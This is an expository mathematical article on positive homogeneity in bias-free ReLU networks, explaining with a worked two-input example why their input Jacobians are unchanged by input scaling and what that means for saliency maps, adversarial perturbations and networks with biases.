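# Positive homogeneity of ReLU networks and the scale-invariance of their input Jacobians: consequences for saliency maps and gradient-based attacks

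## What are positive homogeneity and an input Jacobian?

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates weighted sums with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the network's layers add no constants, called biases, the network is positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In such an image classifier, doubling every pixel value doubles every class score. The input Jacobian, which contains the rates at which each score changes with each pixel, stays the same.

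Saliency maps use those rates to show which parts of an input a score depends on, and gradient-based attacks use them to find small changes that make a classifier err. How rescaling the input affects the rates therefore matters for both techniques.

Most classifiers in everyday use have biases, so exact homogeneity is usually a deliberate design choice. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed every additive constant from several image-denoising networks. The resulting networks worked well at noise levels far outside their training range. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a recent network with the same design.

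### The network and its scores

A feedforward network passes its input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to every entry. The last layer skips the ReLU. With three layers, the whole network is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

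Each entry of an intermediate layer is a hidden neuron, and the number that goes into its ReLU is its preactivation.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) treats convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, as a special case of the general layer. Their weight matrix is sparse (most entries are zero), and the same few numbers recur in every row. For example, sliding the filter (1, −1) along four inputs multiplies them by the matrix with rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Pooling layers shrink an image by summarizing small windows of it. Average pooling also multiplies by a fixed matrix. Max pooling passes on the largest entry in each window, so it acts as a fixed matrix as long as the same entries remain the largest.

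A classifier's last layer has one output per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. With two classes, a single score is enough, since its sign can give the class. Homogeneity holds for the logits but not for the probabilities. For example, doubling the logits from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0 raises the first class's probability from 0.73 to only 0.88.

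### Positive homogeneity

A function f is positively homogeneous of degree k if

f(αx) = α^k f(x) for every α > 0.

"Homogeneous" alone will mean homogeneous of degree 1. *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (Gowda, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) also allows α = 0. We exclude zero to avoid discussing derivatives at the origin, where a ReLU network usually has a kink.

The ReLU is the simplest example. Multiplying z by a positive α does not change its sign, so ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). With α = 2, both sides are 6 if z = 3 and 0 if z = −3. The equation fails for negative α. With α = −1 and z = 3, the left side is 0 and the right side is −3.

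The squared length of a vector has degree 2. A function of degree 0 is constant along each ray, the set of points αx with α > 0 for a fixed x.

The sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}), a standard choice in older networks, is not positively homogeneous of any degree. Homogeneity of degree k would require σ(α · 0) = α^k σ(0) for every α > 0. Since σ(0) = 1/2, this means 1/2 = α^k · 1/2, so k must be 0. A function of degree 0 would have the same value at 1 and 2, but σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

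### The Jacobian and the regions where it is constant

The following small network will serve as the running example:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases, and the sign of f gives the class. At (3, 1) the preactivations are 4 and 1, so f = 4 − 3 = 1. At (6, 2) they are 8 and 2, so f = 8 − 6 = 2. Both points belong to the positive class.

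The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. With a single output it has one row, the gradient ∇f(x). To compute it for a ReLU network, one first notes which ReLUs are on at x, and which inputs win each max-pooling window if there are any. That record is the activation pattern. While the pattern holds, each ReLU either passes its preactivation through or outputs zero, so the three-layer network above (without pooling) has the Jacobian

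J(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2021), in *Slope and generalization properties of neural networks*, give this product for any depth. In the running example both ReLUs are on at (3, 1), and the gradient is 1·(1, 1) − 3·(1, −2) = (−2, 7). Raising x₂ by 0.01 therefore raises f by 0.07. At (6, 2) both ReLUs are still on, and the gradient is again (−2, 7).

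The inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region. On each one the network is a single affine function, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and the Jacobian does not vary in its interior. The running example has four:

| ReLUs that are on | Where | f(x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > 2x₂ | −2x₁ + 7x₂ | (−2, 7) |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ 2x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
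| second only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > 2x₂ | −3x₁ + 6x₂ | (−3, 6) |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ 2x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |

In the last region f is zero, so its sign does not determine a class. On the border between two regions the derivative generally does not exist. At (2, 1), for example, the second preactivation is zero, and the gradient is (−2, 7) on one side of the border and (1, 1) on the other. Software still returns a gradient there, usually by setting the ReLU's derivative to zero.

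The term "linear region" has no settled meaning in the literature. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions that are not equivalent. Some define a region by which neurons are active, others only by the function the network computes, and they differ on whether a region must be connected, convex or full-dimensional. One small bias-free network in the paper has seven regions under the paper's first definition and three under its last.

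Whether regions are defined by activation patterns or by slopes rarely matters for Jacobians. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that the slope changes whenever a single neuron switches, which makes the two definitions give the same regions. The running example satisfies this assumption because its four gradients all differ.

### Saliency maps and adversarial perturbations

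A saliency map assigns each input feature a number that measures how much the feature matters to the output. The gradient version for deep image classifiers comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). They started from a linear score, w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is approximately linear near any given image, with the gradient in place of w. Their map takes the absolute value of each entry of the gradient and, for color images, the largest value across the color channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. They differentiated the logit. For another visualization in the same paper, they preferred logits to probabilities because a class's probability can rise merely through a fall in the other scores. At (3, 1) in the running example, the map is (2, 7), or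 (−2, 7) with the signs kept, so x₂ ranks first.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that changes the predicted class. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) look for the smallest δ, by some measure of length, for which the network gives x + δ the output that the attacker wants. If any change of class will do, the length of the smallest such δ is the adversarial distance ρ(x). This distance doesn't depend on the true label, so one can approximate it on unlabeled data too, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. In the running example, moving from (3, 1) to (3, 0.8) flips the class, since f falls to 3.8 − 3·1.4 = −0.4.

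It is no accident that this perturbation changes x₂, the feature at the top of the saliency map. For a small δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ,

with equality as long as x + δ stays in the same linear region. Here the formula gives 1 + 7·(−0.2) = −0.4, which is exact. A large entry in the gradient makes a feature salient, and it also makes that feature a cheap one to tamper with. Simonyan and colleagues had already offered this second reading of their maps, as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. Papernot and colleagues turned it into an attack. They computed the Jacobian, which they call the forward derivative, and built from it "adversarial saliency maps" that pick out the features to alter. Against LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, the method produced the desired wrong answer 97.10% of the time while changing 4.02% of the pixels on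 average.

The gradient map is the gradient at x, whereas an attack has to move from x to another class, and the Jacobian may change along the way. Etmann and colleagues note that for real networks the region around x where the scores are affine is typically too small to reach the nearest class boundary. The Jacobian at x therefore gives only an estimate of the distance to that boundary.

### Three scalings that are easy to confuse

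Scaling the input means replacing x with αx and leaving the network unchanged. The definition of positive homogeneity above uses this scaling when f is a function of x.

Much of the theory of how networks train uses "homogeneity" to describe scaling the weights instead of the input. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), a network is L-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c, with the input fixed, multiplies the output by c^L. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) also defines homogeneity through the weights. For a plain bias-free ReLU network, L is the number of layers, because each layer contributes one factor of c. Scaling the weights this way also multiplies the input Jacobian by c^L.

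A network with biases can also scale this way if its biases scale along with its weights. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) gives the required factors. If we multiply the weights of successive layers by c₁, c₂ and so on, we must multiply the bias of layer l by c₁c₂⋯c_l. This multiplies the output by the product of all the factors. So a network with biases can scale exactly in its parameters without being homogeneous in its input.

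The two degrees can also differ. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) tracks them separately and assigns linear self-attention (a simplified form of the attention mechanism in language models) degree 2 in the parameters and degree 3 in the input.

One can also rescale a single hidden neuron by multiplying its incoming weights, and its bias if it has one, by some λ > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by λ. The ReLU's output is then multiplied by λ, which the division cancels, so the network's function and its Jacobian stay the same at every input. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with the one-neuron network w₂·max(w₁x, 0), which is the same function for the weights (λw₁, w₂/λ). They are concerned that some weight-dependent measures of a network's complexity can grow without limit as λ increases,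 even though the network's predictions don't change.

Applying each scaling to the running example at (3, 1), with a factor of 2, gives different results:

| Change | Value of f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | (−2, 7) |
| double the input, to (6, 2) | 2 | (−2, 7) |
| double every weight | 4 | (−8, 28) |
| double the second neuron's incoming weights, halve its outgoing weight | 1 | (−2, 7) |

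From here on, scaling means scaling the input unless the text says otherwise.

### The central claim

For a bias-free ReLU network,

J(αx) = J(x) for every α > 0,

wherever the derivative exists. Such a Jacobian is scale-invariant. The claim combines two facts. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous in its input, as are the preactivations of all its hidden neurons, a property that Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, take as their starting point. And differentiating lowers the degree by one: the gradient of a function of degree k has degree k − 1, as Gowda and colleagues state the rule. For k = 1 that leaves degree 0, which is to say no dependence on scale.

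The claim is about bias-free networks and does not hold for ReLU networks in general. Mohan and colleagues warn that if a hidden layer adds a fixed constant, rescaling the input can switch ReLUs on or off. This can change the Jacobian.

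## Why does scaling the input leave the Jacobian of a bias-free network unchanged?

Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number multiplies every preactivation by that number. No preactivation changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay on. The input affects the Jacobian only by determining which ReLUs are on, so the Jacobian stays the same.

A shorter proof ignores the layers and uses only the equation f(αx) = αf(x), so it covers every homogeneous function, however the network computes it. The layer-by-layer proof is still useful because it also shows what software returns at points where the derivative doesn't exist.

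### Layer by layer

Let z_l be the preactivations of layer l and h_l the outputs of its ReLUs. A bias-free network with L layers starts from h₀ = x and computes

z_l = W_l h_{l−1} and h_l = D_l(x) z_l,

where D_l(x) is the diagonal on/off matrix of layer l. The output is f(x) = z_L, and the Jacobian is

J(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁.

The weights don't depend on x, so it is enough to show that the matrices D_l are the same at αx as at x. The proof is by induction on the layers:

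- In layer 1, the preactivations at αx are W₁(αx) = αW₁x, which is α times those at x.
- Suppose that z_l(αx) = αz_l(x) for some layer l. A positive factor leaves every sign alone, so D_l(αx) = D_l(x).
- The ReLU outputs are then h_l(αx) = D_l(x)·αz_l(x) = αh_l(x). Multiplying by W_{l+1} gives z_{l+1}(αx) = αz_{l+1}(x), and the argument moves on to the next layer.

Every factor in the product is therefore the same at αx as at x, so J(αx) = J(x). At the last layer, the induction also gives f(αx) = αf(x), which Mohan and colleagues prove in the same way for their denoisers. Substituting each layer into the next gives f(x) = J(x)x, so a bias-free network multiplies each input by a matrix that depends on that input.

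In the running example, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −2), and W₂ is the row (1, −3). At (3, 1) both ReLUs are on, so D₁ is the identity matrix and the gradient W₂D₁W₁ is (−2, 7). At (30, 10) both preactivations are ten times as large, so both ReLUs stay on and the gradient is the same. At (1, 2) the preactivations are 3 and −3, so D₁ has the diagonal entries 1 and 0 and the gradient is (1, 1). Shrinking that input to (0.1, 0.2) changes the preactivations to 0.3 and −0.3, which have the same signs, so the gradient is still (1, 1).

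The argument fails for a negative factor because the preactivations no longer keep their signs. At (−3, −1), the preactivations are −4 and −1, so both ReLUs are off and the gradient is (0, 0) instead of (−2, 7).

The proof also shows the shape of the linear regions. All points on a ray from the origin share one activation pattern, so a region that contains x contains the whole ray through x. The four regions of the running example are wedges that meet at the origin. Moving an input straight toward or away from the origin never crosses a border, so only a change of direction can take it into another region.

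### The same argument for other layers

The induction relied on two properties of a ReLU layer: at any given input it acts as a matrix, and scaling the input doesn't change that matrix. The induction also works for any other layer with both properties.

| Layer | Matrix it applies at a given input | What could change the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, convolutional, average pooling | fixed weights | nothing |
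| ReLU | diagonal, with entries 1 or 0 | a change of sign |
| Leaky ReLU, PReLU | diagonal, with entries 1 or a | a change of sign |
| Max pooling, min pooling | a single 1 in each row, at the winning entry | a change of order within a window |
| Skip connection by addition | M + I, where M is the matrix of the bypassed layers | a change in M |
| Skip connection by concatenation | M stacked on I | a change in M |
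| Batch normalization at test time, without shifts | diagonal, with entries γ/√(v + ε) | nothing |

Multiplying by a positive number changes neither signs nor order, so none of these matrices changes.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero, and a PReLU learns a during training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves homogeneity for every activation function made of two linear pieces that meet at zero, whatever their slopes. The break has to be at zero because a ReLU with its break at 1 computes ReLU(t − 1), which is an ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1.

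For pooling, Hesse and colleagues allow any rule that is linear or that selects an entry by its rank in the window. Max pooling over a window with the entries 4 and 1 selects the 4. If the entries are doubled to 8 and 2, it selects the same position. Taking the median of three entries would also work.

A skip connection carries a layer's input h past one or more layers and then adds it to their output or concatenates the two. If the bypassed layers multiply h by a matrix M, addition gives Mh + h, and concatenation gives the entries of Mh followed by those of h. Both results scale with h.

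Batch normalization needs more care. At test time the standard layer computes

γ(z − m)/√(v + ε) + β

for each channel. Here m and v are a mean and a variance stored during training, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. There are two shifts in this formula, m and β, and both have to go. What remains multiplies z by a fixed number. Mohan and colleagues do exactly this in their denoisers, keeping the scale and removing the shifts, and Etmann and colleagues likewise count the stored means among a network's biases. When Uhlmann (2026), in *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications*, lists batch normalization among the layers that break positive homogeneity, this is no contradiction, since the standard layer includes the shifts.

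### From the function alone

Now let f be any homogeneous function. Pick a direction v and a small step t. Homogeneity gives f(αx + αtv) = αf(x + tv) and f(αx) = αf(x), so

[f(αx + αtv) − f(αx)] / (αt) = [f(x + tv) − f(x)] / t.

The left side is the difference quotient at αx with step αt, and the right side is the one at x with step t. As t goes to zero, so does αt, and the two limits agree. Taking v along each coordinate axis shows that every partial derivative is the same at αx as at x. Etmann and colleagues use this argument.

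In the running example, raising x₂ by 0.01 from (3, 1) increases f from 1 to 1.07. Raising it by 0.02 from (6, 2) increases f from 2 to 2.14, so the change in f divided by the change in x₂ is 7 in both cases.

One gap remains, since partial derivatives can exist at a point where a function isn't differentiable. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, close it by applying the same cancellation to the error of the linear approximation. They conclude that f is differentiable at αx exactly when it is differentiable at x. The derivative therefore exists on all of a ray or on none of it. (The origin belongs to no ray except its own trivial one.)

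The same calculation proves the rule that differentiating lowers the degree by one. For degree k, the numerator on the left picks up a factor of α^k and the denominator a factor of α, so

J(αx) = α^{k−1} J(x).

Doubling x doubles the gradient of its squared length, 2x, and quadruples the Jacobian of linear self-attention, which has degree 3 in its input. For a function of degree 0, scaling the input by α > 0 multiplies the Jacobian by 1/α. Among homogeneous functions whose derivative is not zero everywhere, only those of degree 1 have a scale-invariant Jacobian.

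The difference-quotient proof reaches some networks that the layer-by-layer proof can't handle. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1.

Since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s for every s, this network computes f(x) = x, which is homogeneous, even though its hidden layer has biases and its activation pattern changes along a ray. At x = −0.5 only the first ReLU is on, and at x = −2 only the second is on. The derivative is 1 at both points because the effects of switching one ReLU off and the other on cancel.

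### Euler's identity

Fix x and read f(αx) = α^k f(x) as an equation in α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α gives

J(αx)x = kα^{k−1} f(x),

and setting α = 1 gives Euler's identity, J(x)x = k f(x). With a single output it reads ⟨∇f(x), x⟩ = k f(x). For degree 1 the factor k disappears, which leaves the equation f(x) = J(x)x from the layer-by-layer proof.

At (3, 1) in the running example, the gradient is (−2, 7), and its dot product with the input is −2·3 + 7·1 = 1, which is the value of f. At (1, −2), only the second ReLU is on, so the gradient is (−3, 6). The identity gives −3·1 + 6·(−2) = −15, which matches the direct calculation f = 0 − 3·5 = −15.

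The usual textbook statement of Euler's theorem assumes that f is continuously differentiable, and Etmann and colleagues assume this everywhere except at the origin. This condition is very restrictive for ReLU networks, because their gradients take only finitely many values. With two or more inputs, the space stays connected when the origin is removed, so a gradient that also varied continuously would have to be constant. A bias-free ReLU network with several inputs therefore satisfies the condition only if it computes a linear function. The running example violates it at (2, 1), where the gradient jumps from (−2, 7) to (1, 1).

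Fortunately, the derivation above never moves off the ray through x. Along that ray f(αx) equals α^k f(x), which is a smooth function of α no matter how many kinks f has elsewhere. The chain rule then requires only that f be differentiable at the single point x. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, write this out from the definition of the derivative:

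- Moving from x to (1 + δ)x changes f by ((1 + δ)^k − 1) f(x), by homogeneity.
- The linear approximation of the same change is δ⟨∇f(x), x⟩, and its error shrinks faster than δ.
- Dividing by δ and letting δ go to zero gives k f(x) = ⟨∇f(x), x⟩.

For k = 1, the change in f is exactly δf(x). Ji and Telgarsky, and Lyu and Li, apply the identity to networks as functions of their weights, but they prove it for homogeneous functions in general, so it also applies to inputs.

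Etmann and colleagues instead derive the identity by integration, from f(x) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇f(tx), x⟩ dt. Their argument also holds under the weaker assumption. If f is differentiable at x, it is differentiable at every tx with t > 0 and has the same gradient there, so the integrand is constant.

### Points where a ReLU's input is exactly zero

The running example has no gradient at (2, 1) because its second preactivation is zero there. That preactivation is also zero at (4, 2), at (1, 0.5) and everywhere else on the ray, so the Jacobian doesn't exist at any of these points. Two substitutes for it do exist, and both are scale-invariant.

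The one-sided derivative is the rate at which f changes as the input leaves x in a given direction. Johansson and colleagues build their measure of a network's slope from one-sided rates and show that this measure exists at every input of a ReLU network, including kinks. The difference-quotient equation still holds when t is restricted to positive values, so these rates are the same at αx as at x. For example, f rises at rate 1 as the input moves upward from (2, 1) and falls at rate 7 as it moves downward, and both rates are the same at (4, 2).

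The other is the Clarke subdifferential, a set used in place of the gradient at a kink. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) states that for a piecewise affine function, this set consists of all weighted averages of the gradients in the adjoining regions. At (2, 1) it is the line segment from (−2, 7) to (1, 1). Lyu and Li prove that for a function of degree k, the set at αx is α^{k−1} times the set at x, so for degree 1 the two sets are equal. Euler's identity holds for every member of the set. The dot product of (2, 1) with (−2, 7), (1, 1) or any weighted average of the two is 3, which equals f(2, 1).

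Software returns a single matrix instead of a set. Deep-learning libraries compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which multiplies out W_L D_{L−1} ⋯ D₁W₁ and needs a convention for the slope of the ReLU at zero. Any number from 0 to 1 is a valid choice for the ReLU on its own, according to *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024). PyTorch takes the smallest valid choice for functions that are convex near the point, according to its documentation, which gives 0 for the ReLU. TensorFlow also uses 0, as *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) reports.

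With any fixed convention for the ReLU derivative at zero, each entry of D_l depends only on whether a preactivation is positive, negative or zero. Multiplying by α > 0 preserves all three cases, so automatic differentiation returns the same matrix at αx as at x, even at a kink. At both (2, 1) and (4, 2), it returns (1, 1) if the derivative at zero is set to 0, (−2, 7) if it is set to 1, and (−0.5, 4) if it is set to 1/2. Tied entries in max pooling also stay tied, so a fixed rule such as "the first one wins" selects the same entry at αx as at x.

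The invariance holds in exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding can turn a preactivation of exactly zero at x into a tiny nonzero number at αx, which may change whether a ReLU is active. Scaling by a power of two avoids this, barring overflow or underflow, because it changes only the exponents of the stored numbers.

At a kink, software can also return the same wrong matrix for every positive multiple of an input. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* gives two equivalent ways of writing ReLU(s): ReLU(−s) + s, and the average of that with ReLU(s). If the slope of ReLU at 0 is set to 0, the computed slopes of the three expressions at s = 0 are 0, 1 and 1/2. A worse case is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals x₁ and so has gradient (1, 0) everywhere. Automatic differentiation returns (0, 0) at (0, 1) and at every positive multiple of it.

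If a network has hidden biases, the derivative that software computes can depend on the scale of the input even when the function is homogeneous. For the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 from above, software returns the correct derivative of 1 at x = −2 but 0 at x = −1.

The standard argument that kinks rarely matter in practice is that they form a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* shows by counterexample that this argument is flawed as it stands, but proves a correctness result for a class that contains nearly all functions in deep learning. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* proves that the computed gradient is the true one for almost all choices of weights, a result that is more relevant to training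 than to saliency maps.

In a bias-free network, if every ReLU in a layer is off, all later preactivations are exactly zero, and this can happen throughout a region of input space. Adding another ReLU layer to the running example would produce such zeros wherever both existing ReLUs are off. The convention for the ReLU's derivative at zero does not matter there, because D₁ is the zero matrix and the product is therefore zero, which is the true gradient. More generally, a preactivation that is zero throughout a region has zero gradient inside it, so multiplying that gradient by 0 or by 1 gives the same result. Wrong gradients can occur only on the borders of regions, which have measure zero.

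### The converse, and biases in the output layer

Homogeneity is also almost necessary for a scale-invariant Jacobian, since a piecewise affine network has J(αx) = J(x) along all rays if and only if f(x) − f(0) is homogeneous.

One direction follows from the difference-quotient proof. If f(x) − f(0) is homogeneous, that proof shows that scaling the input leaves its Jacobian unchanged. The same is true of f, because subtracting the constant f(0) doesn't change the Jacobian.

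For the other direction, suppose that the Jacobian has the same value A wherever it exists on the ray through x. Start at the origin and move out along the ray. If the ray doesn't run along a border between regions, it crosses only finitely many borders, and between crossings f changes at the constant rate Ax. Because f is continuous, it can't jump at a crossing. Adding up the changes gives

f(αx) = f(0) + αAx for every α > 0.

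Setting α = 1 in this equation gives Ax = f(x) − f(0), and substituting that back gives f(αx) − f(0) = α(f(x) − f(0)), as required. A ray that runs along a border is a limit of rays that don't, so the equation also holds for it by continuity.

The argument needs the number of crossings to be finite, because knowing a continuous function's derivative almost everywhere isn't always enough to recover the function. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1 even though its derivative is zero at almost every point. Piecewise affine networks can't behave like this, and Ji and Telgarsky prove a chain rule along curves that rules it out for a much wider class of functions.

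We can test for scale invariance by comparing the constant terms of the affine functions on the different regions. The Jacobian is scale-invariant if and only if these terms are all equal. Scale invariance implies equal terms because it gives f(x) = f(0) + J(x)x, so the constant term is f(0) on every region. In the running example, all four constants are zero.

A bias in the output layer doesn't change the Jacobian, because it adds the same constant in every region. Adding 5 to the running example changes its values at (3, 1) and (6, 2) to 6 and 7, but the gradient is still (−2, 7) at both points. Euler's identity then gives f(x) − f(0) instead of f(x). At (3, 1), this is 6 − 5 = 1. Hesse and colleagues use the linear model ax + b to show how a bias destroys homogeneity, but the derivative of that model is still a at every input.

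With an output bias, scaling the input can change the predicted class even though the gradient stays the same. If the bias is −1.5, the running example gives −0.5 at (3, 1) and 0.5 at (6, 2), so doubling the input flips the class.

A bias inside a hidden layer usually makes the Jacobian depend on the input's scale. For example, the network ReLU(x + 1) has the constant term 1 where its ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Its derivative is 1 along the whole positive ray, but on the negative ray it drops from 1 to 0 as x falls below −1.

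## What changes when the network has biases?

A single hidden bias is enough to make the running example's gradient depend on the input's scale. With a bias of −2 inside the second ReLU, the network is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 2).

The ray through (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α), where the preactivations are 4α and α − 2. The gradient is (1, 1) for α < 2, where only the first ReLU is on, and (−2, 7) for α > 2, where both are on.

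| α | Input | Preactivations | f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 4 and −1 | 4 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | 8 and 0 | 8 | does not exist |
| 3 | (9, 3) | 12 and 1 | 9 | (−2, 7) |
| 10 | (30, 10) | 40 and 8 | 16 | (−2, 7) |

Tripling the input even reverses the effect of x₁. Raising x₁ slightly increases f at (3, 1) and decreases it at (9, 3).

Biases can make the input Jacobian change when x is scaled. They don't appear explicitly in the Jacobian, which is still W_L D_{L−1} ⋯ D₁W₁, because adding a constant to a preactivation doesn't change its derivative. Hein and colleagues write out the affine function on each region, and the biases appear explicitly only in its constant term. But the on/off matrices D_l depend on the preactivations, which include the biases. Scaling x without scaling the biases changes the balance between the weighted sum and the bias, which can switch a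 ReLU on or off and so change D_l.

A small change in a bias usually does not change the gradient. At (9, 3) the weighted sum going into the second ReLU is 3, so the gradient is (−2, 7) for every bias above −3 and (1, 1) for every bias below −3.

### When hidden biases do no harm

Some networks with hidden biases still have a scale-invariant Jacobian. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 computes x, and deleting its biases leaves ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is also x. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves the general result that if a network with biases computes a homogeneous function, deleting all its biases doesn't change that function.

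The proof compares the network with its bias-free copy. Each bias adds a fixed amount to the difference between them, each weight matrix enlarges the difference by at most a fixed factor, and a ReLU never enlarges it. The two outputs therefore differ by at most some constant C for every input. If both functions are homogeneous, a difference of δ > 0 at x becomes αδ at αx, which exceeds C for large α, so the functions must be equal everywhere.

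Together with the converse in the previous section, this shows that a ReLU network with biases has a scale-invariant Jacobian if and only if deleting its biases changes its output by the same constant at every input. The biased running example does not meet this condition, since deleting the −2 changes f by 1 − 4 = −3 at (3, 1) and by 3 − 9 = −6 at (9, 3).

Networks often start out homogeneous and lose the property in training. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) points out that a ReLU network with all biases set to zero at initialization is homogeneous at that point. If the biases stay at zero, the network can't approximate any non-homogeneous continuous function arbitrarily closely, so for most targets training has to change the biases.

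The effect on trained classifiers can be large. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, trained image classifiers with and without biases and then multiplied the test images by factors between 1 and 0.0001. The networks with biases had these accuracies, in percent:

| Network and dataset | Factor 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 10.28 |
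| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 | 10.00 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 1.01 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 0.10 |

The bias-free networks had the same accuracy at every factor. The accuracy of the biased networks fell to about chance as the factor shrank, because the logits of a nearly black image are close to f(0), whatever the image shows. Adding darkened images to the training data didn't prevent this at factors of 0.001 and 0.0001.

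This experiment measures predicted classes, not Jacobians, and a bias in the output layer alone could also make the class change when the input is scaled. The experiment therefore shows that scaling can change these networks' predictions, but it doesn't show how often scaling switches their ReLUs.

### Scaling the biases along with the input

Homogeneity returns if we scale the biases too. Write f(x; b) for the output at input x when b lists all the biases. Then

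f(αx; αb) = αf(x; b) for every α > 0.

If the input and all the biases are scaled by the same α > 0, the first layer's preactivations become W₁(αx) + αb₁ = α(W₁x + b₁). They keep their signs, and the induction from the previous section carries the factor α through the remaining layers. No ReLU switches on or off, so the input Jacobian satisfies J(αx; αb) = J(x; b). In the running example, doubling both the input (3, 1) and the bias −2 gives preactivations of 8 and −2. The output doubles from 4 to 8, and the gradient is still (1, 1).

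This is a special case of the earlier rule for rescaling weights and biases together. The factor is α for the first layer and 1 for the rest, because multiplying the first layer's weights by α has the same effect as multiplying the input by α. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves the general rule by induction.

Another way to see joint scaling is to turn the biases into weights. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds one extra input y and replaces each bias b with the product b·y. Two extra ReLUs per hidden layer carry y forward, using y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). The resulting network h has no biases and satisfies h(x, 1) = f(x), so a network with biases is equivalent to a bias-free network with one input held at 1. Scaling x but not y changes the direction of (x, y), which can switch ReLUs on or off.

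Replacing b by b/α in the joint scaling rule gives

f(αx; b) = αf(x; b/α) and J(αx; b) = J(x; b/α).

Making an image three times as bright therefore has the same effect on the Jacobian as dividing every bias by three. At (3, 1) with a bias of −2/3, the second preactivation is 1/3, so both ReLUs are on and the gradient is (−2, 7). The gradient is the same at (9, 3) with a bias of −2.

Etmann and colleagues use joint scaling to build a homogeneous function out of any ReLU network. They fix an input x ≠ 0 and let the biases grow with the length of a second input y:

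g(y) = f(y; b‖y‖/‖x‖).

Multiplying y by α multiplies its length, and hence the biases, by α, so g(αy) = αg(y). At y = x the biases have their original values, so g(x) = f(x; b). Each x has its own g, which is guaranteed to agree with the network only at inputs of the same length as x, so the construction doesn't make the network itself homogeneous.

### Splitting the output into an input term and a bias term

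For a bias-free network, Euler's identity recovers the output from the gradient and the input. With biases it needs a second term:

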